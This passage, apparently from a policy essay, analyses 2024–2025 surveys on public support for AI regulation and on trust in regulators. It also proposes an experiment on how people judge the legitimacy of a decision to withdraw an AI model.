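Large surveys from the two years before the June order show strong support for regulating AI but much less confidence in those who would regulate it.

| Survey | People asked | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, United States | 5,410 adults, August 2024 | 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far; 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively; 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly |
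| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, United States | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly; 72% wanted independent experts to test AI for safety |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | About 48,000 people in 47 countries, November 2024–January 2025 | 70% thought AI needed regulation; 43% thought existing laws were adequate |
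| Pew Research Center, 25 countries | Adults in each country, first half of 2025 | In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China |

In Pew's American figures, 58 per cent fear that the government will do too little to regulate AI, and 62 per cent doubt that it will regulate well. These add up to 120, so at least 20 per cent of Americans must hold both views. The two are compatible, since a person can reasonably want regulation and doubt the government's ability to carry it out. A politician who cites only the first figure as support for a new agency, or only the second as opposition to one, leaves out what these people think.

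In the August 2024 survey, Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI, and 62 per cent had little or none. In its international survey the following year, it asked whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI, and 47 per cent did not. The change in wording may explain part of the difference, since people may feel warmer towards their country than towards their government, but a new president had also taken office between the two surveys. In the later survey, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. Some people seem to have been judging the president rather than any regulator, and their answers could reverse after an election.

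Gallup's question about slower development is more informative than asking only whether rules are good, because it includes a downside. But that downside is vague, and people might answer differently if the rules delayed a cancer drug by a year, or if they had just lost access to a model they used at work.

Support for independent experts should also be interpreted cautiously. Survey questions about "independent experts" don't specify their employers, funders or friends. Real evaluators such as METR have all three, and critics object to them on those grounds. The result is good evidence that people don't want companies to evaluate their own models, but it doesn't show that they would accept any particular evaluator.

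International averages hide even larger differences between countries. In Pew's survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, but only 22 per cent of Greeks did. These figures measure trust, so they don't show that India's regulators are better than Greece's. Answering O'Neill's question of whether the trust is well placed requires evidence about what the regulators do.

Unlike such polls, an experiment can show which features of an institution would make people accept it, by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same body. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran this kind of experiment in four countries, on organisations that deal with economics, security and climate change. Both how an organisation made decisions and how well it performed affected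 whether people saw it as legitimate. This supports Scharpf and Schmidt's view that acceptance has several sources.

The experiment didn't cover AI, and reading a description is different from losing access to a model one relies on. But researchers could apply the method to the dispute over the June letter by describing the same decision to withdraw a model and varying only whether the president or an agency made it, whether officials published their reasons and whether the company could appeal. If published reasons made a large difference even among the president's supporters, the administration would have a practical motive to release its seven pages.
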